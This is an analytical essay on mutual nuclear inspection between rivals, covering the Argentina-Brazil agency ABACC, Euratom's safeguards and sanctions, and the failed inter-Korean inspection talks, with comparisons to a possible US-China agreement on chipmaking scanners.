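In July 1987, Argentina's President Alfonsín took Brazil's President Sarney to see the Pilcaniyeu enrichment plant. Argentina had never opened the plant to the public, and it let Sarney in before Brazil had admitted to enriching any uranium itself.

Brazil reciprocated in stages. In September 1987, shortly before telling the public, Sarney sent an envoy, Rubens Ricupero, to tell Alfonsín that Brazil could now enrich uranium. In April 1988 Alfonsín visited the navy's enrichment plant at Aramar, in Iperó, and that November Sarney visited the plant at Ezeiza where Argentina planned to separate plutonium from spent fuel. The head of Brazil's nuclear energy commission, Rex Nazareth, had advised Sarney against exchanging visits because he expected, correctly, that each one would create pressure for more openness.

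Ricupero thought Brazil's success with enrichment helped. As long as Argentina was ahead, Brazil's nuclear establishment resisted any agreement that might lock Brazil into second place. Once the two countries were level, the establishment was easier to persuade.

A presidential tour shows that a plant exists, where it is and roughly how big it is. It gives the visitor no right to come back, and it doesn't show how much uranium has passed through the plant or whether there is another one elsewhere. To answer those questions, the two countries needed common accounts and a way to check them.

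Specialists from both sides worked on this for several years. The joint working group, which became a permanent committee in 1988, met about every four months. ABACC officials told Dunlap that a technical group had also met monthly from the mid-1980s to work out a common accounting system. *“A verification cotton” between crystals* dates the drafting of the system later, under the presidents who took office in 1989 and 1990, and says it took a year. Both accounts may be right if the earlier group did preparatory work. In both accounts, the specialists were writing the rules before anyone had decided to create an agency.

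In September 1990 Brazil's new president, Fernando Collor, went to Cachimbo and threw a spadeful of lime into one of the shafts to mark its closure. In November he and Argentina's new president, Carlos Menem, met at Foz do Iguaçu and adopted the common system, the SCCC. They also agreed to negotiate a safeguards agreement with the IAEA and to bring the Treaty of Tlatelolco into force.

Marco Marzo, a Brazilian safeguards specialist who later became ABACC's Secretary, recalled that the presidents surprised the drafters of the SCCC by announcing an organisation to run it. The drafters had expected the Brazilian and Argentine nuclear commissions to inspect plants in each other's countries. Any anomaly would then have set one government directly against the other, whereas a separate agency could deal with it first.

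The agency would also stand between the two countries and the IAEA. Bernadino Campos, a former Brazilian naval officer, compared it to cotton wool packed between two crystals. He wanted outsiders to be able to inspect Brazil's programme without too much risk of industrial espionage.

The treaty of July 1991 set up ABACC. In it, Argentina and Brazil also gave up the right they had long claimed to "peaceful" nuclear explosions, for purposes such as excavation. Their reason was that nobody could tell a peaceful device from a weapon. When ABACC's inspections began in 1992, each country had for the first time a full declaration of the other's nuclear material and inspectors with the right to check it.

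Marzo said the IAEA's inspectors at first doubted that ABACC could do serious technical work, and it took three years to convince them. The Quadripartite Agreement came into force in March 1994, and the Treaty of Tlatelolco took effect for both countries the same year. Argentina joined the NPT in 1995 and Brazil in 1998. Even then, Brazil kept screens around its centrifuges at Resende, which prevented inspectors from seeing everything.

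### Why did they do it?

Historians and political scientists disagree about the main cause. João Resende-Santos and Charles Kupchan think Argentina and Brazil were caught in a real security dilemma, in which each developed nuclear technology as insurance against the other. On this view, the rivalry ended because Argentina became too weak to continue it. Argentina had nearly gone to war with Chile in 1978 and lost a war to Britain in 1982, and its economy was shrinking.

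This helps to explain why Argentina usually pushed harder for an agreement. However, the first nuclear accord came two years before the defeat, and Brazil was also struggling, with heavy foreign debts and a military government that was losing control. There is little evidence that either side was afraid. The University of Birmingham's *Workshop on The Origins of Argentina Brazil Nuclear Cooperation* (2012) concludes that their political rivalry never became a nuclear one. That may go slightly too far, given the flights over Pilcaniyeu and Brazil's efforts to catch up in enrichment, but the two countries seem to have competed mostly for prestige and technology.

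James Doyle, John Redick, Mitchell Reiss and Paulo Wrobel put more weight on what Brazil and Argentina had in common. Both countries considered the NPT discriminatory, and both saw American attempts to deny them technology as a bigger threat than each other's programmes. Spektor's reading of the newer documents supports this view. He argues that Brazil opened up to Argentina partly to resist pressure to join the NPT, and Ornstein's account of Argentina's motives is very similar.

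Argentina and Brazil had both objected to the NPT since 1968, and their diplomats worked together against it in international bodies, yet they did not sign a nuclear agreement with each other until 1980. Their shared objection is good evidence of motive but cannot explain the timing. The change came in 1979, when they settled the river dispute. American pressure had also increased by then, which gave them more to resist together.

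American policy contributed to the building of the secret plants as well as to the later decision to open them. Documents published by the Wilson Center show that the Carter administration tried to stop Brazil from getting enrichment technology from West Germany. A 1978 US law then cut off nuclear exports to countries without comprehensive safeguards, and Argentina lost its fuel supply for a reactor it was building in Peru. Argentine officials said this was why they built Pilcaniyeu.

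Washington eventually changed its approach. Early in 1984, a State Department official told the Argentine embassy that the United States would welcome mutual inspections or a joint renunciation of nuclear devices, according to another document from the Wilson Center. These were the two parts of Findley's plan. The US government later helped pay to train Argentine and Brazilian specialists in nuclear accounting and verification.

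Isabella Alcañiz and Sara Kutchesfahani emphasise the network of scientists who knew each other from training courses and conferences. Sonia Fernández Moreno of ABACC similarly told Dunlap that trust began among engineers and later reached political leaders. Scientists did stay in contact during the river dispute, and they wrote the accounting rules. But the engineers at Atucha already favoured cooperation in 1974, and Geisel made them wait. In 1990 the presidents bypassed the specialists when they decided to create an agency. The network therefore explains the design of the system better than it explains why the governments wanted one.

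Etel Solingen links the breakthroughs to civilian rule and to leaders who wanted to open their economies. Civilian rule cannot explain how cooperation started, because military governments settled the river dispute, signed the 1980 accord and gave Brazil advance notice about Pilcaniyeu. It explains much better why the plants opened, since no foreign president toured a secret enrichment plant until both countries had civilian governments.

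Alfonsín and Sarney had their own reason for these visits. Spektor argues that the visits helped them assert authority over nuclear programmes that their militaries had largely run. This makes sense, because a president who has promised to show a plant to his neighbour can insist that his own officers let him in too. It did not always work. In 2005 Sarney said that he had ordered the military to close Cachimbo and that they had disobeyed him, although Castro Neves suspected him of exaggerating his own role.

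The sequence of events suggests that these causes mattered at different times. The river settlement made cooperation possible, resentment of the NPT and of American policy gave both governments a reason to pursue it, and civilian presidents extended it to the secret plants. It is hard to be more precise because this is a single case and so much changed within a few years.

### Did inspections create trust or record it?

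The political scientist Jacques Hymans calls the inspection system "more a symptom than a cause" of growing trust, and Mallea and colleagues broadly agree. Dunlap gives inspections more credit, writing that ABACC created the confidence the two countries needed before they could join the wider treaties.

The timing suggests, though it does not prove, that inspections recorded trust that already existed between the two governments. If inspections had created that trust, the governments should have been wary of each other until 1992 and relaxed afterwards. But Alfonsín had already taken several risks on Brazil without being able to check what it was doing. He went ahead with the 1985 summit weeks after the flights over Pilcaniyeu, accepted a doubtful explanation for the Cachimbo shafts, and showed Sarney an enrichment plant before Brazil had acknowledged having one.

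These risks were fairly small, though. Neither country was close to a full weapons programme, as Americas Quarterly (2015) reports from the documents, and each had some idea of the other's technical limits. Mallea and colleagues wonder whether the two would have stayed so calm if either had been enriching on an industrial scale. The United States and China could not be reassured in the same way, because both already have large chip industries.

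The trust was also limited to certain people. Alfonsín, Sarney and their diplomats may have trusted each other, but they could not vouch for all of their military officers. Argentina's foreign ministry knew in 1985 that Sarney did not fully control his armed forces. Argentina could therefore trust Sarney and still not know what was happening in a laboratory run by his air force, so inspections could help even when the leaders got on well.

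Suspicion persisted after inspections began. Spektor quotes a leaked American cable from 2009 in which Argentine officials said how they would respond in the unlikely event that Brazil left ABACC or developed a nuclear weapons capability. They would demonstrate their own abilities with an advanced peaceful project, such as a nuclear-powered icebreaker. He also describes an argument within Argentina over the IAEA's Additional Protocol. Opponents feared that signing it would make ABACC redundant and that Argentina would lose its only means of looking into Brazil's programme.

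## How does Euratom inspect states of equal standing?

Euratom's inspectors have had to work around weapons programmes, while ABACC's never have, because Argentina and Brazil both gave up nuclear explosives when they created ABACC. France tested its first bomb in 1960, two years after the Euratom treaty took effect, and Britain already had nuclear weapons when it joined in 1973. Euratom applied the same rules to civil plants in both countries as in countries without nuclear weapons.

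### An American condition and a German worry

Belgium, France, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and West Germany signed the Euratom Treaty in Rome on 25 March 1957. They were short of energy and wanted to build up nuclear industries quickly. Anne-Friederike Mildenstein, a legal officer at the European Commission, writes in the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Nuclear Law Bulletin No. 114* (2026) that they included safeguards mainly to get access to American fuel. The United States, the world's largest supplier of nuclear material, insisted that buyers use its exports only for civilian purposes and keep them traceable. She adds that safeguards also offered a way to stop West Germany from developing nuclear weapons.

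Neither purpose required France to give up nuclear weapons. France could satisfy the Americans by keeping American uranium out of its weapons. Because the controls covered all six countries, they could restrain West Germany without singling it out, which probably made them easier for Bonn to accept.

In lithography, the closest equivalent to the American condition would be a Dutch requirement that buyers of EUV machines keep each machine traceable. The Netherlands could impose this whether or not the United States and China had agreed on anything else.

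### Declared use, not the absence of weapons

Article 77 of the European Union's *Consolidated version of the Treaty establishing the European Atomic Energy Community* (2016) requires the Commission to satisfy itself that nuclear materials "are not diverted from their intended uses as declared by the users". These materials include ores, natural uranium, enriched uranium and plutonium. The Commission must also make sure that users follow the treaty's supply rules and any conditions that Euratom has accepted from outside suppliers. Euratom has nuclear cooperation agreements with nine countries, including the United States, Canada and Australia.

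If a company declares a batch of enriched uranium as fuel for a power station, inspectors will expect to find it in the fuel store, in the reactor or among the spent fuel, in amounts that match the records. The company is in breach if it has passed the uranium to a weapons laboratory, but also if it has used it for some other civilian purpose without declaring the change.

NPT inspectors do daily work similar to that of Euratom's inspectors, but they are checking a promise not to acquire nuclear weapons, so they draw different conclusions. Euratom can conclude that France's civil uranium is where it should be. It does not try to show that France has no bombs, and the Euratom treaty does not forbid them.

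Article 84 of the Euratom Treaty bars Euratom from treating materials differently based on their intended use. This rule and an exemption for defence material allow one system to cover both France and Germany.

A lithography agreement could borrow this idea. Each fab would declare what its scanners were for, and inspectors would check that the fab used them that way. The two governments would not have to agree on which of them deserved advanced chips. However, uranium diverted from its declared use leaves a gap in the accounts, while a scanner can print AI chips instead of phone chips without being moved, so an inventory would not reveal the change. Inspectors would need some information about the masks or finished wafers, which chipmakers guard more closely than a list of machines.

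Euratom inspectors look mainly for errors in an operator's accounts and for differences between a plant and its declared design. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency bulletin notes that Euratom does not routinely use methods meant to find undeclared activity, such as environmental sampling, but the study it cites dates from 1997. If practice has not changed much since then, Euratom is a better model for checking known fabs than for finding secret ones.

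### Powers over companies

Euratom places most duties on the companies and laboratories that hold nuclear material, not on governments. Under Article 78, anyone who builds or runs a nuclear plant must declare its basic technical characteristics to the Commission. Article 79 requires operators to keep records of the material they use, produce and transport. Operators must tell their own government what they have sent to the Commission, but the government has no right to intervene. Under ABACC, by contrast, the accounts go through the national authorities.

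The Commission has some powers that the IAEA lacks. It must approve the chemical process that a plant uses to treat spent fuel, so it can influence how the plant works before there is anything to inspect. It can also require operators to deposit surplus plutonium or enriched uranium in a store that it supervises. Euratom formally owns the enriched uranium and plutonium under its safeguards, although the holders have an unlimited right to use them. Intel and SMIC would be very unlikely to accept a similar arrangement for their scanners.

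Article 81 of the Euratom Treaty gives inspectors access "at all times" to all places, data and people connected with the nuclear material, as far as their task requires. Inspectors must show proof of their authority. The host government may send officials with them, but the officials must not delay them. The treaty does not require advance notice.

If anyone refuses to admit the inspectors, the Commission applies to the President of the EU's Court of Justice, who must decide within three days whether to order the inspection. When waiting would be dangerous, the Commission can issue the order itself and ask for the President's approval afterwards. National authorities must then make sure the inspectors get in.

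The Commission can punish a company that breaks the rules in one of four ways, which Article 83 lists in order of severity:

- a warning;
- the loss of special benefits, such as financial or technical help;
- up to four months under outside administrators;
- the loss of some or all of its nuclear material.

Governments can also be in breach. The Commission can give a member state a deadline to end an infringement and, if the state misses it, take the case directly to the court. In most other areas of EU law, the Commission must first give the state a formal chance to reply.

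These powers work only if governments cooperate. National officials must enforce any court order for access. The Commission and the government concerned must agree on who will administer a company, and the government must ensure that the company complies with any sanction. European governments have reasons to cooperate. The six founders were NATO allies, and Euratom's members share a court whose judgments they accept on many other subjects, from farm subsidies to mergers.

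The United States and China could copy Article 81 word for word, but if one of them turned inspectors away from a fab, the other could not go to court, because no court has authority over both countries in such disputes. The parts of Euratom that seem easiest to transfer are therefore the ones that work before a dispute, such as common accounting rules and direct reports from companies. Even these would require each government to let its companies report to a body it did not control.

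### Who the inspectors are

The Commission recruits and employs Euratom's inspectors directly, whereas ABACC borrows inspectors for each mission. The Commission must consult a country's government before an inspector's first assignment there, but not before that inspector's later visits.

The treaty sets no rule on inspectors' nationality. It does not reserve posts for each member state and, unlike ABACC, does not bar inspectors from plants in their own country. Nationals of the inspected states do serve as inspectors. Hansard's *Euratom safeguards inspectors* records a British minister telling Parliament in 1989 that 16 of the inspectors were British, all of them permanent Community civil servants.

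Euratom's independence thus depends on who employs its inspectors rather than on where they come from. Mildenstein, who herself works for the Commission, argues that direct employment, free from any member state's influence, gives the greatest possible independence. However, the Soviet Union complained that Western Europe was inspecting itself, and the IAEA now makes its own checks under a separate agreement.

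Employment alone might not be enough to keep American and Chinese inspectors independent of their governments. A European official can reasonably expect to spend a whole career in Brussels or Luxembourg, but an American or Chinese inspector would probably go home eventually, and their government might ask what they had seen.

Euratom announces most of its inspections in advance, so that operators can adjust their schedules. The Commission considers this acceptable because diverting material is technically difficult at many plants, including power reactors. It also makes some visits unannounced or with at most 48 hours' notice. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency bulletin counts 82 such visits in 2020 and 62 in 2021. Britain left the system at the end of 2020, which may explain part of the fall.

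The UK government's *Nuclear Safeguards Bill Fact Sheet Euratom Safeguards Inspections* describes how Euratom compared operators' declarations with their accounts, and the accounts with the plant's daily operating records. Inspectors did part of this work at their desks and part on site. The extent of their physical checks depended on the type and amount of material a site held.

### The uranium that left Lingen by mistake

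The European Commission has put a company under administration only once. The company was Advanced Nuclear Fuels (ANF), which ran a fuel plant at Lingen in West Germany. ANF regularly received uranium from its parent company in Richland, in the United States, and returned the empty containers. *Commission Decision of 1 August 1990* (1990) describes how ANF sent some of the containers back full.

On 8 May 1990, staff moved a pallet with two containers to take out one box of uranium pellets. They left the pallet outside, close to the store for empty containers, and forgot about it. Three boxes of uranium were still in the containers. On 11 May another employee put the pallet on a lorry during preparations for a shipment of 72 empty containers. The employee in charge saw labels warning of radioactive material, assumed they were out of date, and replaced them with labels for empty containers.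 The lorry took the consignment to Luxembourg airport, and a cargo plane flew it to Seattle. On 15 May it reached Richland, where a routine radiation check revealed the uranium. ANF informed the Commission the next day.

The three boxes held about 147 kilograms of material. If it was all uranium dioxide, the uranium in it weighed

147 × 238 ÷ 270 ≈ 130 kg.

A British member of Parliament gave the same figure when he asked about the incident (Hansard, 1991). One box contained uranium enriched to 2.7% and the other two contained uranium at 3.95%, so the shipment included roughly 4.6 kilograms of uranium-235. That is about 6% of what the IAEA counts as a significant quantity for low-enriched uranium. The seals showed that nobody had removed any material on the way.

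The Commission accepted that ANF had not meant to divert anything, but still treated the breach as serious. ANF had exported enriched uranium without notifying the Commission in advance, and its accounts still listed material that had left the country. The Commission thought the company had made a series of careless mistakes and had no second check that would have caught them. Because the plant shipped containers regularly, the same thing could happen again. The Commission concluded that a warning would be too mild.

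The European Commission's *Commission Decision of 20 August 1990* (1990) appointed an administrator, Etienne Van der Stricht, and two deputies for four months from 21 August. The West German government had agreed to the appointments. The administrators could enter any office, read any document and give instructions to managers and staff, but only on matters connected with safeguards, and ANF kept control of the rest of its business. They were to review the plant's internal rules, change them if necessary and make sure people followed them.

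ANF went to court in October. It argued that it had already tightened its procedures, partly on the orders of the regional environment ministry, and that the Commission could simply have sent inspectors. An appeal normally suspends a Euratom sanction, so the Commission asked the court to enforce this one immediately. The Court of Justice's *Order of the Court* (1990) granted the request on 7 December, two weeks before the four months ended. The judges acknowledged that ANF had received more than 350 consignments from Richland since 1979 and had made no such mistake when returning the containers. But they gave more weight to ANF's failure to notice the loss until someone else reported it.

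ANF did not oppose the administration while it lasted, so the case does not show what would happen if a company refused to obey the administrators. ANF did continue its legal challenge, arguing that the Commission could punish only ongoing infringements and that the sanction was disproportionate. The Court of Justice's *Judgment of the Court (Sixth Chamber) 21 January 1993* (1993) addressed both arguments, and the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency bulletin cites it as authority for the Commission's power to act against past as well as continuing infringements.

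Lingen is good evidence that Euratom can make a private company change how it works. It is much weaker evidence that Euratom can detect missing material, because the parent company found the uranium, ANF reported it, and Euratom's inspectors had not noticed that it was missing.

### Civil plants beside military ones

Inspectors had a larger role at Dounreay, a nuclear site in northern Scotland with both military and civil installations. Euratom safeguards applied to the civil ones.

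Article 84 of the Euratom Treaty exempts material intended for defence from safeguards while it is being specially processed for that purpose, and afterwards while it is in a military establishment. On a strict reading, uranium meant for a warhead stays under safeguards until the special processing begins. In practice the exemption is wider. According to the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency bulletin, all material that a nuclear-weapon state intends for military purposes falls under national authority, whether or not those purposes involve weapons.

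Euratom's inspections are simplest where a site can physically separate its military and civil work, as Dounreay did. Some French plants, or parts of them, may handle material for both. Under Euratom's regulations, the Commission and the nuclear-armed state agree on how far the normal rules apply to such plants.

The European Commission's *Commission Decision of 4 March 1992* (1992) describes failures in accounting for nuclear material on Dounreay's civil side. After a stocktake in March 1991, inspectors told the operator, the UK Atomic Energy Authority, that it was not recording all transfers of material. The operator modified a plant that recovered uranium from scrap, but the unrecorded transfers continued. In November, a new stocktake showed an unacceptably large gap between the recorded and actual amounts of uranium. The operator shut the plant and informed Euratom.

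Inspectors then looked for ordinary explanations and found several. The operator had not measured the uranium in some tanks, had left some material out of the November count, and seemed to have underestimated the weight of some waste. Staff washed out the plant and counted again. By February 1992 the gap was much smaller and no longer significantly different from zero. The Commission found no sign of diversion and issued a warning. It also required the operator to report on its improvements at least two weeks before restarting the plant, and again within a month of resuming normal operation.

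The Commission gave Dounreay only a warning for months of poor records but put ANF under administrators for one misplaced pallet. It reasoned that Dounreay's plant had already closed, so there was no immediate danger of a repeat, whereas ANF was still shipping containers. A sceptic might instead attribute the difference to ownership, since Dounreay belonged to the government of a nuclear-weapon state and ANF was a private company.

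The wider record does not suggest that the Commission spared the nuclear-armed states, Britain and France. Five of the eight sanctions it has imposed were against operators in those countries, four in Britain and one at a French plant at Cadarache. Two others went to Spanish operators, and all except the Lingen sanction were warnings. Britain and France also had some of the largest nuclear industries, so the count does not show that the Commission was especially strict with them.

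The United States and China would probably both want a defence exemption for their fabs. Because both would use it, the exemption would treat them more equally than Euratom's treats France and Germany, but it could also do more damage. Euratom does not limit how many weapons France may have, so leaving French military material unchecked does not undermine the treaty. If a lithography agreement capped the number of scanners, either side could get around the cap by putting extra scanners in an exempt fab. The agreement would have to count those machines somehow, even if inspectors could not see what they printed.

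### New rules in 2025

The treaty's safeguards chapter leaves the details of record-keeping and reporting to a regulation, which the Commission writes and the member governments approve through the Council. The Commission issued such regulations in 1976, 2005 and 2025.

The latest revision began with an evaluation in 2022, which found that the 2005 rules had worked but were becoming less effective as technology changed. The Commission proposed new rules in December 2023, the Council approved them in February 2025, and they took effect on 6 July (European Commission, 2025). Some of the old reporting annexes remain valid until October 2028, according to VATESI, Lithuania's nuclear regulator.

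The new European Union regulation reduces the burden on users who hold only small amounts of material and requires more electronic reporting. It has templates for new kinds of plant, such as underground waste repositories and novel reactors. Operators of certain complex installations must also consider safeguards at the design stage. Euratom still checks declared use, but the risk of weapons use now also affects how much an operator must report. According to the regulation's preamble, reporting duties should reflect how suitable a material or plant is for non-peaceful purposes.

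Euratom could go twenty years between regulations because reactors and fuel plants change slowly, but chipmaking changes quickly. Technical rules written into a US–China treaty could be out of date within a few years. It would be better to follow Euratom and put them in a regulation that can be replaced while the treaty stays in force, though the two governments would need a much faster way to agree on updates.

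### What Britain had to build

Britain left Euratom on 31 January 2020, but Euratom's rules applied there until the end of that year. Britain then had to take over the inspections that the Commission had carried out since 1973.

Parliament passed the Nuclear Safeguards Act in 2018 to provide the legal basis. The Office for Nuclear Regulation, which already regulated nuclear safety, took over inspecting civil material and reporting to the IAEA. It needed its own inspectors and a system to process operators' accounts. Britain also had to negotiate new safeguards agreements with the IAEA, because Euratom was a party to the old ones. It had to negotiate new cooperation agreements with suppliers such as the United States, Canada and Australia, and now has one with Euratom as well.

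Britain could replace Euratom's accounting more easily than its outside scrutiny. Euratom's safeguards had covered all of Britain's civil nuclear material. As a nuclear-weapon state, Britain accepts IAEA safeguards only under a voluntary offer. The Office for Nuclear Regulation's *Safeguards annual report 2025* (2025) records 31 IAEA inspections, all at four facilities on two sites. A British regulator now carries out routine inspections at most British plants.

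After one member left, Euratom continued with the other 27. An inspectorate with only two members could not continue in the same way if one left.

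## Where has mutual inspection between rivals failed?

In 1992, the year ABACC's inspections began, North and South Korea set up a commission to arrange inspections of each other's sites. It met for ten months but arranged none. Dunlap points out that ABACC is still the world's only bilateral nuclear safeguards agency. Any account of why it worked therefore rests on one case, but failed attempts elsewhere give some idea of which explanations hold up.

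### What the two Koreas promised

By 1991 South Korea correctly suspected that the North was building a plant at Yongbyon to separate plutonium from spent fuel. The North objected to the American nuclear weapons in the South. That September President Bush announced that the United States would withdraw its short-range nuclear weapons from abroad, and in December South Korea's president, Roh Tae-woo, declared that none remained in his country.

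The two Koreas agreed on a Joint Declaration on denuclearisation on 31 December. They renounced nuclear weapons and also promised not to enrich uranium or separate plutonium, a promise that Argentina and Brazil never asked of each other. In *Regional Non-Nuclear Options from South Korea's Perspective*, Cheon (2015) suggests that the North wanted better relations with the United States and Japan, both of which insisted on inspections first.

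The inter-Korean denuclearization declaration left the details of inspection to a Joint Nuclear Control Commission. Article 4, in the text published by South Korea's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (1992), provided for inspections of subjects "chosen by the other side and agreed upon between the two sides", so either side could refuse a site the other had named.

The Korean declaration took effect on 19 February 1992, 30 days after the two prime ministers signed it. ABACC's founding treaty took five months to take effect, which Marzo (2025) treats as a sign of strong political support in both congresses. The Korean case suggests that speed is weak evidence of support. A more important difference is that Argentina and Brazil had adopted their accounting rules before they signed, while the Koreas signed first and tried to write the rules afterward.

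### How many sites, at what notice, and whose bases?

South Korea presented an inspection plan at the commission's first meeting, in March 1992. Accounts of the plan give different numbers, but they seem consistent. Cheon describes a limit of 56 places a year on each side, 20 of them military bases. *Joint Declaration of South and North Korea on the Denuclearization*, a timeline by the American non-profit NTI, lists 16 regular and 40 special inspections, which also makes 56. The 40 surprise inspections in The Dong-Ilbo's *Declassified files reveal tense nuclear talks* (2026) are probably the special ones.

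The South proposed regular inspections every quarter at sites both sides had agreed on. It also proposed special inspections, for which the inspecting side would choose the site and give 24 hours' notice, and the other side could not refuse. The North argued that this plan violated Article 4 and wanted five days' notice and joint agreement on every site.

The number of inspections was reasonable. Fifty-six on each side makes 112, as many as ABACC carried out in Argentina and Brazil in 2024. But only 17 of those were unannounced, and ABACC visits nuclear facilities, not airbases. The South wanted to make most of its visits at a day's notice, including some to military bases in a country with which it had never signed a peace treaty.

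The North's reading of Article 4 was fair, since a site that one side chooses alone is not one that both have agreed on. But the South also had a fair point about verification, because a country with a secret plant would not agree to a visit there. The drafters had put both principles into one sentence without deciding which took precedence.

The two sides also disagreed about what to exchange. The North offered access to Yongbyon, and in return wanted to inspect every American base in the South at the same time. The South wanted to exchange nuclear plants for nuclear plants and bases for bases. Seoul thought access to Yongbyon was worth much less than access to bases that no outsider had seen, because the IAEA was about to start inspecting the North's nuclear plants, as it had the South's since 1975. In December 1991, Seoul had proposed a trial in which the North would visit Kunsan airbase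 and one civilian nuclear plant while the South visited Sunchon airbase and Yongbyon, but the North put off an answer.

The underlying difficulty was that the weapons had belonged to a third country, the United States. The North said it could not rely on Roh's assurance that they were gone, because he had no authority over them. Only inspections of American bases could settle the matter, and neither Seoul nor Washington would open all of them.

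### The collapse

In June 2026 South Korea's unification ministry released 3,836 pages of transcripts from 32 rounds of talks held between December 1991 and January 1993. In them, delegates call each other gangsters and robbers. In December 1992 a South Korean delegate produced a photograph of Kim Il Sung, the North's founder, beside Stalin. The North's chief delegate tore it up, apparently before he realised Kim was in it.

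By then the talks had become a dispute about Team Spirit, the annual military exercise South Korea held with American forces. The South had cancelled the 1992 exercise as a gesture. In October 1992, with no inspections agreed, it offered to cancel the next one if the North accepted inspection rules by the end of November and allowed a first visit by 20 December. The North wanted the cancellation first. Analysts told The Dong-A Ilbo that it may also have been waiting for the South's presidential election that December. On 25 January 1993 the North refused to negotiate further until the South cancelled the exercise. The South said it would go ahead, and the commission never met again.

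In June 1992 the North told the South that IAEA inspections had already removed all suspicion, but the IAEA's samples suggested that the North had separated more plutonium than it had declared. The agency asked for special inspections, the North refused, and on 12 March 1993 it announced that it was leaving the NPT. It suspended the withdrawal that June, but the two Koreas never carried out an inspection under their declaration. According to The Korea Times' *N. Korea's nuclear capabilities grow 100,000 times over 30 years* (2026), the South's unification minister now considers it unsustainable to pursue complete denuclearisation.

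The Korea Times' *Dossier reveals chaos behind Koreas' nuclear negotiations in early 1990s* (2026) reports that two of the people who reviewed the transcripts for release disagree about the main reason for the failure. Park Yong-han, of a defence research institute in Seoul, emphasises that the North wanted to discuss its nuclear programme with the IAEA, not with the South. Chung Seung-hoon, who once ran the South's office for inter-Korean talks, thinks the demand for surprise inspections was too coercive and that the South relied on pressure without offering incentives.

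Chung is probably right about the tactics, although the South had offered incentives. It had cancelled an exercise and given up enrichment and plutonium separation by early January 1992, before the commission existed, so all it could do later was threaten to bring the exercise back. It is less clear that milder terms would have led to useful inspections. A government that was hiding plutonium might have accepted five days' notice at agreed sites because inspectors would have found little.

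Cheon, writing when the talks still seemed likely to resume, gave three reasons for what he called a temporary failure. The two sides barely trusted each other, and the North's political system resisted any openness. Neither Korea could do much to watch the other from a distance, either, so verification depended entirely on visits, the most intrusive method. The United States and the Soviet Union had exchanged data, set up hotlines and notified each other of military activities for years before they allowed inspectors in.

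The United States and China are better placed than the Koreas were on this last point, since both have satellites and large intelligence services. These can find a new fab under construction but would have much more trouble counting the scanners inside it.

The two Koreas did eventually inspect each other's sites. In December 2018 their armies withdrew 22 guard posts that stood within a kilometre of each other in the demilitarised zone, and troops from each side then visited the other's posts, according to the South Korean Ministry of National Defense's *2020 Defence White Paper* (2020). The two governments still had little trust in each other, but both were checking guard posts, from a list they had agreed beforehand. The arrangement did not last, and North Korea began rebuilding its posts in 2023. Even so, it suggests that hostile states can manage a small inspection if neither has to expose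 much.

### Lists without inspectors in South Asia

India and Pakistan do not inspect each other's nuclear installations. In 1988 they agreed not to attack them, and every January since 1992 each has given the other a list of the sites it wants the agreement to cover, with their locations. They continued these exchanges after they fought at Kargil in 1999.

The lists only tell India and Pakistan which of each other's sites they have promised not to bomb. Both governments have a reason to name their sites, because the promise doesn't protect a plant missing from the list. But neither can send anyone to check what happens at a listed site, or whether the other has left something out. No outside body does this checking either, because most of India's military nuclear work and all of Pakistan's is outside IAEA safeguards.

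Dunlap wonders whether a body like ABACC might work better between India and Pakistan than in Korea or the Middle East, because both countries have nuclear weapons and neither would be inspecting from a weaker position. He thinks they could cooperate technically, and that the will to accept regular inspections would be hardest to find. He also counts their almost 25 years of coexistence as nuclear-armed neighbours as progress towards mutual confidence. That seems generous, because each side may have held back out of fear of retaliation, which requires no confidence in the other's declarations. The two countries also exchanged air and missile strikes again in May 2025.

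### An ABACC for the Middle East?

Orpet Peixoto, a Brazilian who was one of ABACC's two planning and evaluation directors when Dunlap interviewed them in 2014, believed that parts of the system could work even in the Middle East. The obvious obstacle is that Israel has unacknowledged nuclear weapons and its neighbours have none. An ABACC covering all nuclear material would require Israel to declare its weapons programme, while its neighbours would mostly declare plants that the IAEA already monitors.

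Middle Eastern governments have never reached the stage of negotiating inspection details such as notice periods. In the multilateral arms control talks of 1992 to 1995, Egypt wanted Israel's nuclear programme on the agenda, and Israel wanted peace and normal relations first. Iran and Syria did not take part. Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, so Iran would have good reason to fear that an inspector's report might help them choose the next targets. India and Pakistan, by contrast, exchange lists of their nuclear sites under an agreement not to attack them.

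### What ABACC's officials thought they had needed

Peixoto and his Argentine counterpart, Sonia Fernández Moreno, told Dunlap that founding ABACC had required three conditions:

- technical alignment, meaning that the two countries had made their nuclear accounting systems compatible;
- political and military confidence in each other;
- willingness to submit to the strict requirements of an inspection agency.

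Fernández and Peixoto disagreed about whether other countries could create a body like ABACC. Fernández was doubtful because trust between Argentina and Brazil had begun among their engineers, and she did not expect that to happen elsewhere. Peixoto was more hopeful, but noted that ABACC had depended on years of technical groundwork. Both thought that most governments would rather join a nuclear-weapon-free zone than an inspectorate. Dunlap's figures support this, with 114 countries in such zones and two in ABACC.

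ABACC's methods are easier to transfer than the institution itself. ABACC has had a technical cooperation agreement with a South Korean safeguards institute since 2006, but learning how ABACC samples uranium does not by itself bring South Korea any closer to inspecting North Korea. VeSPoTec's *New Perspectives on Nuclear Verification* suggests using ABACC's expertise to help build an inspectorate for nuclear disarmament.

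*Brazil-Argentina Critical Minerals Cooperation*, a 2026 paper from the Rio de Janeiro think tank CEBRI, examines whether the two countries could build something like ABACC for lithium and niobium. It attributes ABACC's survival to distance from the foreign ministries, continuity among technical staff, symmetrical verification, and a shared vital interest in avoiding a nuclear arms race. The distance from the foreign ministries looks overstated, because each country's ministry has a seat on ABACC's Commission.

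CEBRI finds that these conditions "do not map neatly" onto minerals. The two countries restrained each other in nuclear matters to avoid a catastrophe, but in minerals they compete for income. Brazil has the stronger industry, and Argentina's lithium companies often prefer Chinese partners who have money ready. So even after 35 years of successful inspections, the two governments still lack a reason to cooperate on minerals. CEBRI recommends starting with working groups on tracing and certifying minerals, and creating an agency only if pilot projects succeed.

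### Do the conditions explain the failures?

The verdicts below are judgements from the histories, and the scanner comparison with the United States and China follows separately.

| | Technical alignment | Confidence | Willingness to accept inspection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Argentina and Brazil, 1990 | Yes, common rules | Strong between presidents, weaker towards the militaries | Yes |
| The Koreas, 1992 | Little, no common rules | Almost none | South largely, North no |
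| India and Pakistan | Possible, but not attempted | Little | No, only lists |
| Israel and Iran | None | None | Not from each other |

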